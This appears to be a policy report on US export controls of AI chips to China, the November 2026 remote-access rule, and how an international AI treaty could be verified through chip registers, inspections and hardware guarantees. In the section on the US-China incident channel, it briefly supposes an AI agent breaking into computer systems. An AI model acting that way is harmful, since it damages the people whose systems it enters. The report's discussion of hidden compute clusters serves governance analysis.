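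### The rule for the whole world

Restrictions on China alone leave room for companies elsewhere to resell or rent chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to address this by requiring licenses to export AI chips to almost any country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers, with few limits for eighteen close partners and national quotas for many others. The rule also controlled the export of the weights of some advanced models.

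The chip industry objected strongly. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the quotas covered a wide range of mainstream products, regardless of the cluster's size or use (SIA, 2025). Foreign governments also protested. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Nobody therefore knows how well the quotas would have worked. They failed politically because the United States had tried to restrict China's access by rationing chips to friendly countries, and those countries pushed back. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS instead warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US law, and that supplying chips to train AI for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military use.

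### Selling weaker chips, and a buyer who refuses

US policy on which chips could be sold directly to China also changed several times. The government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed limited exports later that year. In January 2026 it made exports of the more powerful H200 possible too. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case decisions for chips whose export it would previously have been expected to refuse. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit suggests that BIS was responding to the H20, which combined limited processing power with high memory bandwidth.

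The licences came with conditions. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment, and the exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and give BIS a list of intended remote users. These conditions govern who gets the chips and how fast the chips are. None concerns the safety of the AI systems that Chinese companies build, although a licence would be an obvious place for such a condition.

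By then the Chinese government had begun to limit imports itself. In autumn 2025 its regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. The Institute for Progress expected the bans to end soon or be narrowed, because Chinese factories could not meet demand, and thought Beijing might be holding out for better chips. A year later the government was still delaying hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong.

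Bargaining may be part of the explanation, and President Trump has given China some reason to wait. In November 2026 he suggested that the United States could sell China Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Still, China has given up a good deal of compute to protect its own chipmakers. Its government is trying to prevent dependence on American chips, and any plan to control Chinese AI through that dependence has to account for this.

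### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips from the start. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on a US blacklist, rented Nvidia A100s under the first rules. The US government took four years to act. BIS published its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

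Since November, companies in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence to buy H200s, whatever they want them for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries too high. Before then, a Malaysian company could buy 5,000 H200s without a licence and rent them to a Chinese developer. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped, how much and to whom. BIS can add more countries to the list.

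The company also needs a licence because of its customer, and would still need one if the data center were in Japan or Germany. The rule applies to advanced chips bound for any foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, 2026). These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

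The requirement covers everyone who ships, resells or holds the chips, if they know what the data center will do with them. It still applies after delivery, so an operator that bought its chips for European customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company has to ask BIS first, even if someone else imported them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that foreign data centers owned by American companies have no exemption from this part of the rule.

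Suppliers cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS expects them to keep records of how a data center checks its customers, including whether those customers are Chinese-owned. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers a go-between from outside China who trains or supplies models for a user in China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

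An exemption lets a data center serve Chinese companies without a licence if they use its chips only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user, and if the supplier files a report. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. TikTok's parent ByteDance, for example, could keep renting chips to rank videos but not to train a chatbot.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule could amount to anything from a near-total ban to supervised renting.

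The same rule also addresses how Huawei obtained processors from TSMC through other companies. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is meant for an AI data center unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in China or one of the five newly restricted countries.

### What 12 million TPP allows

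An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At the useful speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed in the earlier example, and with 7.8 × 10^6 seconds in 90 days, these chips would deliver

750 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The 750 chips would need just over a year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies ship more than twice the computing power of those chips as a small order, without a licence.

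A developer willing to wait could still train a useful model on 750 chips. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take about 130 days, and training Kimi K2 Thinking, which used 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would take about five and a half months. Training Kimi K3 would take at least ten months, which is too slow for a company that wants to keep up.

Chinese companies would gain little by renting a small amount of compute from each of many data centers. BIS adds up the capacity of data centers that share work, even if only a network connects them. To keep the roughly one million H100e they rent abroad under the threshold, Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centers with 750 H100s each. They could in principle run finished models this way, because the copies do not need to communicate, but they could not train a large model.

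### Is the rule legal, and can anyone enforce it?

BIS has authority over exports of goods, software and technology. For many years it told cloud companies that renting out computing power did not export any of these, because the customer receives no chip. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under the export laws (Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). BIS had lobbied for the bill. The Senate has not passed it, and if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without a vote, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

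BIS went ahead without the new law. It argues that it regulates the chips, not the service. When an operator starts using a chip for a forbidden purpose, BIS treats this as a new transfer of the chip, which needs a licence. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, had already argued in May that BIS could attach such conditions to exports. This approach is easiest to defend for new shipments. The legal basis looks weaker for chips that arrived abroad years ago, and WilmerHale found that the rule does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rental deals "contestable".

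The government seems to have disagreed internally about the rule. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations.

The threat of losing future chips may matter more in practice than the legal details. Operators who miss the February deadline face restrictions on later exports, and a data center that cannot buy Nvidia's next generation of chips will soon have trouble finding customers from any country. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced a few days before the rule that data centers there would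 have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The biggest gap may be in the United States. Delivering a chip to an American data center is not an export, so the rule does not seem to stop Chinese companies from renting there. Tan warned that closing only the foreign route would push them to do so. Industry insiders cited in the Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times say Chinese AI companies are already looking for ways into American and European data centers through local firms with no obvious link to China. The insiders consider this risky and doubt it would provide clusters big enough to train new models.

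A shell company can hide its owners, though, and a developer can spread its work over several providers. Cloud companies generally do not look at what their customers run. US government auditors have found that BIS already struggled to enforce the hardware rules. It now also has to police how chips are used in data centers worldwide.

Banks including Citigroup and Standard Chartered are asking their data center clients who uses their chips and want proof that they comply with export controls, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. This helps BIS enforce the controls, because data centers need loans and banks can therefore demand answers that BIS would have trouble getting.

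### The first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said two days after the announcement that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models (Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*). Alibaba said it might have to scale back its long-term plans for new data centers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, since they may have to rent from their larger rivals. DeepSeek and other buyers already wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

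The chip curbs stopped lending sooner than they stopped access to computing power. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* describes four loans in trouble, worth almost $8 billion in total, for data centers or chips that would serve ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent. The largest is a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which has facilities in Malaysia. S&P analysts told clients that lenders would stay cautious even if the government withdrew the rule the next day.

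Asian data center companies have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, often with customer contracts as security, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Some lenders anticipated the risk of US restrictions, and one proposed loan would have to be repaid immediately if the US put Tencent on a blacklist.

All this concerns new capacity. As of early December, there was no good evidence of how many rented chips Chinese companies had lost, and there may be none until BIS decides on the first licences.

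### The case for denial

Most of these rules follow a strategy of denial, which means keeping as much compute as possible out of Chinese hands. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress calculated what this could achieve in 2026 by comparing how much compute the United States and China would each gain that year, measured in units of Nvidia's B300 chip.

| Scenario for 2026 | US gain divided by China's gain |
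|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 |
| No sales, but smugglers divert 4 percent of US chips | 11 to 12 |
| Nvidia sells China 26 percent of its planned output as B30As | 4 |
| All US chip companies sell on the most generous terms | 0.9 |

The B30A in the third scenario was a proposed chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. A cluster of B30As would have cost Chinese companies only about 20 percent more to build than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

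The institute expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents and assumed that three quarters of them, or 5.17 million, would stay in the United States. It expected Chinese companies to make 167,000, and dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives the ratio of 31. Because the Chinese figure is so small, each percent of American production that leaks to China adds about 40 percent to what China makes for itself.

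The result is just as sensitive to the forecast of Chinese production. If China made twice as much, the ratio of 31 would fall to about 15. The institute cited estimates of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents for Huawei in 2026. Epoch's later figure of 880,000 H100e is equal to at least 220,000 B300 equivalents, so Huawei seems to have exceeded all of those estimates. American companies would still be far ahead, but by less than the table suggests.

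Critics of denial say that it creates a protected market for Huawei. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, calls the controls great news for Chinese chipmakers, who now have the whole home market to themselves (Pak, in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). The institute answers, convincingly for the next few years, that Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because it is short of memory and chipmaking tools, so more customers would not enable it to make more chips. The Chinese government would also make sure Huawei has customers, whatever the United States sells.

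The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. When DeepSeek has to train its main model on Ascends, its engineers find the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can fix them. Large, certain demand also makes it easier to finance new memory factories and give Chinese toolmakers a chance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told NPR that Chinese chipmakers could begin to catch up with demand from 2027, after four years of working to replace the tools they lost. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the controls, because China had been trying to make its own chips long before 2022.

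### The case for dependence

The opposite strategy is to let Chinese companies keep using American chips so that the suppliers can cut them off when it matters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that China should stay reliant on American technology, which also earns his company money. Tan makes a case for the strategy that does not depend on Nvidia's interests. Tan argues that blocking remote access could quickly reduce China's AI capacity if its AI development became more threatening, but that the United States can do this only once. Doing it early would bring a modest gain and remove the option in an emergency.

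Renting also gives the supplier information. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and with some effort what kind of work they do. US intelligence agencies can legally demand data about foreigners from American providers. When a Chinese developer moves its training to Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, that source of information disappears. The move also makes it harder to regulate AI through compute, because a foreign supplier could require safety tests as a condition of renting, but nobody abroad can attach conditions to the use of Huawei's chips.

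These advantages apply far more to renting chips than to selling them, because a supplier who has sold chips can only refuse to sell more. Such a refusal still hurts the buyer, but slowly. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the buyer's stock stops growing, the buyer's share falls by 60 percent in a year. On this reasoning, the US was right to allow rentals in the first ten months of 2026 but wrong to approve H200 sales.

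The United States has started to cut off Chinese companies' access to rented chips, which make up about a third of the compute available to them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold difference in compute is worth 13 months. At that rate, losing a third would set Chinese companies back by about two months. The effect on their best models would probably be larger, because they rented newer chips than they could buy and trained some of their leading models on them. But losing access would not stop Chinese AI development, even in an emergency.

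Waiting would not have made the switch much stronger. The institute expected rented chips to still make up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2027, though of a much larger total. In the meantime, Chinese developers would have gained the use of another 1.8 million H100e abroad. Dependence is therefore a good strategy only if the right moment to use the switch comes before Chinese developers have gained too much, and if the suppliers would use it then. The past four years are not encouraging, because the US government left the gap open while Chinese companies used it to train their best models. When the government did act, it was responding to a scandal about smuggled chips, not to a dangerous new AI system.

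China's own policy further weakens the case for selling it chips freely to keep it dependent. Mike Kuiken, the vice chair of a congressional commission on China, said that Chinese leaders have decided they cannot depend on democracies' technology and intend to steal it, build it or both. Kuiken favours tight controls, but the H200s in Hong Kong support his claim. If China means to end its dependence anyway, selling to it freely will not preserve the suppliers' power to cut it off for long.

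On balance, the case for denial is stronger for chips that Chinese companies would own, and for the tools and memory to make them. It is less clear whether they should be denied rented chips. That depends on whether the United States would ask for anything in return for access, such as safety tests or reports of large training runs. It could do so through the licences under the November rule, but so far it has used them only to restrict who may have chips.

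### How long will suppliers have this power?

Suppliers can no longer keep Chinese training runs below a fixed compute threshold, because Chinese companies already have far more chips inside the country than a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Even a perfect ban on new chips would not change that until the existing chips wear out, and Huawei will have replaced them long before then.

The supplier countries could still keep China behind the frontier. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.5-fold a year, they will reach about 4.6 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028. Epoch estimates that Huawei could make a million H100e that year with Chinese memory alone, which would deliver 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, a thirteenth as much. If the government added another three million H100e, about as much as Chinese companies own and rent today, and used all four million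 for a single run, it would still reach less than a third of the frontier. However, training runs may not grow that fast, and GPT-5 showed that a smaller run can produce a better model.

Most projections show China remaining well behind in chip production. Even in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes no more than a seventh of Nvidia's output, and the Wall Street Journal puts China at least ten years behind in making the best chips. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced AI processors as China in 2025, after adjusting for quality. The ratio rose to between 170 and 180 when only working chips were counted, because so many of Huawei's had defects.

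The lead in that last comparison could shrink if Chinese factories learned to make fewer faulty chips. The institute assumed that only one in eight of China's AI processors were usable, compared with 60 percent elsewhere. By raising that share, Chinese factories could triple their output without new machines, provided they had enough memory to go with the extra processors. Such improvements come with practice, and export controls can do little to prevent them.

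The suppliers can do more to restrict chipmaking tools and memory, as long as they act together. If the Netherlands and Japan stop selling and servicing the tools that SMIC and the Chinese memory makers still get from abroad, China's output could stay small into the 2030s. If the two countries tire of a policy that costs their companies sales, or if Chinese toolmakers succeed, output could grow much faster than Epoch expects. A Chinese scholar who advises his government on AI told The Straits Times that he sees the American curbs as a "window period" for China to develop. He agrees with the supporters of denial that China is behind, and differs from them mainly on how long that will last.

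## How much would an international agreement need from the Chinese government?

Export controls can slow Chinese developers, but only the Chinese government can stop a training run inside China or make a Chinese company report an accident. How much an agreement would need from the government depends on the agreement's purpose. A hotline for AI accidents would need little, while a halt to frontier development would require the government to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers.

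### Five degrees of buy-in

| What the Chinese government does | What this makes possible | Aim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates a regime run by others | Other countries regulate their own developers and chip sales without Chinese retaliation | Rules outside China |
| Matches the regime in domestic law | Chinese developers have to tell Beijing about accidents and large training runs | Sharing incident reports |
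| Declares chips and data centers | Other governments can compare the declaration with their own estimates | Advance notice of large training runs |
| Accepts monitoring of chip factories | Other governments can count new chips as they leave the factory | A cap on training runs, if they also know where the older chips are |
| Admits inspectors | Outsiders can count chips on site and check what they are doing | A cap that others can verify, or a halt if inspectors can also check research |

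Each step usually builds on the ones above it, but the order is rough. A government might well let inspectors into a commercial data center before letting anyone into a chip factory it considers strategic.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

China and the United States are near the top of this table. At a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

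In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo described what the two countries would need in order to alert each other to AI incidents. One likely use of the channel would be to report an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to tell the other side. So even a hotline needs some matching law in China, though it does not require anyone to know how many chips China has.

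In November, President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. For now the agreement is a statement of intent. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

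Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the agreements discussed in the rest of this section are a long way off.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

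The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold. The main 2025 models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all used three to five times the draft's limit. Developers could keep running their existing models but could train them further with no more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data center. Developers would have to show the treaty's technical staff their training code and data.

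To make this enforceable, the draft covers every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold also applies to memory, so a cluster of H20s, which have a lot of memory, would cross it with well under 16 H100e of computing power. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared, monitored facilities. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register with the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before any chips moved.

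Scher and colleagues chose 16 because they calculate that a cluster of that size needs a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An appendix sets out how quickly governments could find the clusters:

- On the first day, those above 10,000 H100e.
- By day 10, those above 1,000.
- By day 100, those above 100.
- Within two years, the rest.

The two-year figure is hard to square with the 120 days in the treaty text. It is probably the more realistic of the two.

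China would have a great deal of power under this treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. A country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, which gives the host 24 hours to open the site. But the Council has to approve each inspection, so China and the United States could each veto any inspection of their own territory. The inspected country also has a say in who the inspectors are, and it does not have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

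The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right, because a country cannot refuse a challenge inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever used this right. If China vetoed a search of a building that American intelligence had good reason to suspect, the United States would probably assume that China was violating the agreement.

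The draft's response to a serious violation seems least likely to survive negotiation. If sanctions and diplomacy fail, a member may sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or bomb its data center, and the other members promise not to treat this as aggression. It is hard to imagine either of these nuclear powers making that promise about attacks on its own territory. A country that wants to leave the treaty must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its covered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

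Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they sketch a path to it in six stages. In the first, the two leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second, the two governments give each other yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centers, and notice of major training runs. They negotiate the limits and test the verification methods in the third stage, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then carefully building superintelligence.

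The agreements of 2026 resemble parts of the first stage. The biggest step for China comes between the second and fourth stages, when it would start letting Americans check what it has instead of only telling the United States.

### A higher cap

Other proposals would restrict much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans and verification studies, four of which set thresholds. Two of those four, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, would ban training runs only above 10^27 FLOP and require licences from 10^25 FLOP.

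A cap of 10^27 would barely constrain Chinese developers at first, because their largest known runs are about 1 percent of that size. American companies would reach the limit years earlier, since Grok 4 already used half of it. The licensing rule would affect China sooner than the cap would, because Kimi K3 was probably near or above 10^25.

Aguirre's plan also omits the on-site inspectors that Miotti's plan and the Berkeley draft both include. It relies instead on limits on the connections between chips, remote off-switches, and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Beijing might find this easier to accept than American inspectors in its data centers, although letting foreigners help control an off-switch would also be a serious concession. But much of this technology is not ready, so for now a government that wants fewer inspectors has to accept weaker verification.

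The higher cap also rests on the unproven assumption that models trained with just under 10^27 FLOP are safe. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous. Anyone who shares their view of the risk will find the lighter plans too permissive, even though they are easier to negotiate.

### What each verification method can establish

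In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-related methods. The table uses those ratings where they exist. "Near" means a method needs engineering work but no new research.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data center exists | Ready for large sites |
| Electricity data | That a site draws a large, steady load | Ready as a rough check |
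| Supply-chain records | Who made, shipped and bought chips | Trade data ready, a chip registry near |
| Inspections | How many chips a known site has, and whether they stay there | Ready |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a participating chip is | Near for software versions |
| Chips with built-in guarantees | How much compute went into a model, without revealing the model | Needs research |

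A data center with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite image classifier that recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that observers can find most data centers with at least about 10,000 H100e, but far fewer of the smaller ones.

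Electricity use can help inspectors decide where to look, but it does not identify AI by itself, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Satellites should be able to find somewhat smaller clusters in China if they run on Chinese chips, because Huawei's chips use a lot of power. At the Horinger site's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, a 10-megawatt data center full of Huawei's Ascend chips would hold fewer than 5,000 H100e.

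**Supply-chain records.** Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would reduce the number unaccounted for worldwide to about a million. Records are least useful for smuggled chips, because the sellers try not to leave any. Smuggled chips may make up a third of the compute inside China.

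Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and install cameras to check that they stay there, without any new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are years away. An early agreement would therefore be more intrusive for China than a later one.

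Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. One approach works like financial accounting. The operator logs every job, inspectors rerun a sample in a data center that both sides trust, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden run. No such data center exists. A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups can answer users' requests but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

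A location check estimates where a chip is by timing its replies to messages from servers at known locations. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure hardware that could support such checks. The checks provide no information about chips that do not take part.

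*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor could certify that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing anything else. It could also block large training runs that lacked a licence. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but warn that early ones may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of up to eight years for chips with the feature built in.

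### Undeclared chips

All these methods work much better on chips that someone has declared. The time a hidden cluster needs for a forbidden run is the size of the run divided by the cluster's speed. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for each H100e, as in the earlier examples, 100,000 hidden H100e would complete 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or 29 days. A cluster of 16 H100e would need about 500 years.

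| Hidden H100e | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

Scher and colleagues assume that chips train models about two and a half times as fast, because they use lower-precision numbers and waste less time. Their assumptions shorten the 29 days to 12 and the 500 years to 200.

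A smaller cluster can break a lower cap. Breaking a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year takes about 79,000 H100e, which would be difficult to hide. Breaking a cap of 10^26 takes about 7,900, slightly below the size that satellites reliably find, and breaking the draft's limit of 10^24 takes only 79. The draft therefore has to cover clusters this small, and it needs far more from China than a higher cap would. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a government actively tries to hide it.

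A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be under 4 percent of the 2.8 million that Chinese companies may have. About a million of those are rented abroad, where the host country can monitor them without Beijing's help. The cluster would be 5 to 6 percent of the roughly 1.8 million inside China, and outsiders don't know the Chinese stock nearly that precisely. Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, thirteen times the size of the cluster. If China declared 1.8 million H100e today, no one abroad could tell whether anything was missing, and the Chinese government might not know either.

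This uncertainty does little harm to a reporting rule. If Chinese companies report accidents from 95 percent of their compute, other countries learn about most accidents, and the missing reports don't make the others less useful. But a single large hidden run can defeat a cap. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be unremarkable today, but if everyone else had stopped at 10^24, it would be a hundred times larger than any legal run. Suspicion alone could destroy the agreement, because American officials who believed that China might have a hidden cluster capable of such a run would be tempted to build their own.

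Existing hidden chips should become less of a problem over time, provided that monitors count every new chip, because AI chips usually last only a few years and their owner could not replace them. But better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, about 1,200 hidden H100e could do what once took 100,000.

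### Why a halt has to cover research

For this reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. Scher cites a study that examined the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

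Inspectors would have to watch people as well. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviews with researchers, automated reviews of a company's code, and full-time auditors inside AI companies. Some are not ready to use. Inspectors would probably need to watch thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide, which is manageable, and most of those people would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. But AI systems do a growing share of this research, and a copy of a model is harder to detect than a team of scientists.

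The draft also relies on whistleblowers. It would require member states to protect anyone who reveals a secret project and to offer asylum to them and their families. China would have to accept that a Chinese engineer could report a state programme to the Americans and then move to the United States. This may be the hardest part of the draft for Beijing to accept, because Beijing would give up control over its citizens as well as its machines.

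### Why Chinese-made chips raise the price

The supplier coalition could count new chips made by TSMC without asking China, but only the Chinese government can let monitors in to count chips made in China. At Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 H100e a year, six weeks' production would be enough for a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. Monitors would therefore have to watch only a few known sites. One precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of certain missile plants for up to 13 years without entering them. Monitors would probably need to see more of SMIC's production than those inspectors saw of a missile plant, because an AI chip is harder to recognise from outside than a missile.

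Location checks and built-in guarantees also need more from China when the chips are Chinese. The US government could order Nvidia to add them, but Huawei would have to build them into its Ascend chips, and foreign experts would have to examine the design before anyone trusted it.

The draft would also limit how the Chinese chip industry develops. If monitors cannot track a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council can cap production, and companies may not develop better AI chips or better ways of making them. These rules apply to everyone, but they would keep China several years behind. In return, the draft presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved. Chinese companies could then buy Nvidia's chips for monitored data centers. Sales of chipmaking tools would still need American consent.

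### Enforcement inside China

Even if the Chinese government signed an agreement in good faith, it would still have to make its officials and companies obey. Local leaders in China advance their careers through growth and investment, and data centers and AI companies bring both. iFlytek is a source of pride for Anhui province, and Guizhou has built a cloud computing industry.

During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. A register of AI chips would probably need similar teams, especially for the smaller clusters that satellites cannot find.

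Companies that own smuggled chips would have a particular reason not to declare them, because the draft requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Serial numbers would help American prosecutors identify the suppliers, who would then risk arrest. The draft suggests that governments buy up chips or offer their owners cheap electricity in monitored facilities, but an amnesty for past smuggling would probably do more to get smuggled chips declared.

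Miotti's plan assumes that each country has an AI regulator with considerable independence from politicians. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, strictly when the leadership cares about the issue and unevenly when it does not. China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent either, but they are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors. An AI agreement could likewise rely on competence and outside checks, as long as the leadership still cared about enforcing it. The greater danger is that the leadership might stop caring once China no longer needed foreign chips.

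### China would have to check the United States too

The Chinese government would have at least as much reason to worry about cheating. The United States has about 14.5 million H100e, based on its 72 percent share in Epoch's data, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 0.7 percent of the American total. A cluster of that size would be easier to hide in the United States than in China, where it would be a larger share of the total, although American companies publish more about their data centers and journalists can investigate them more freely.

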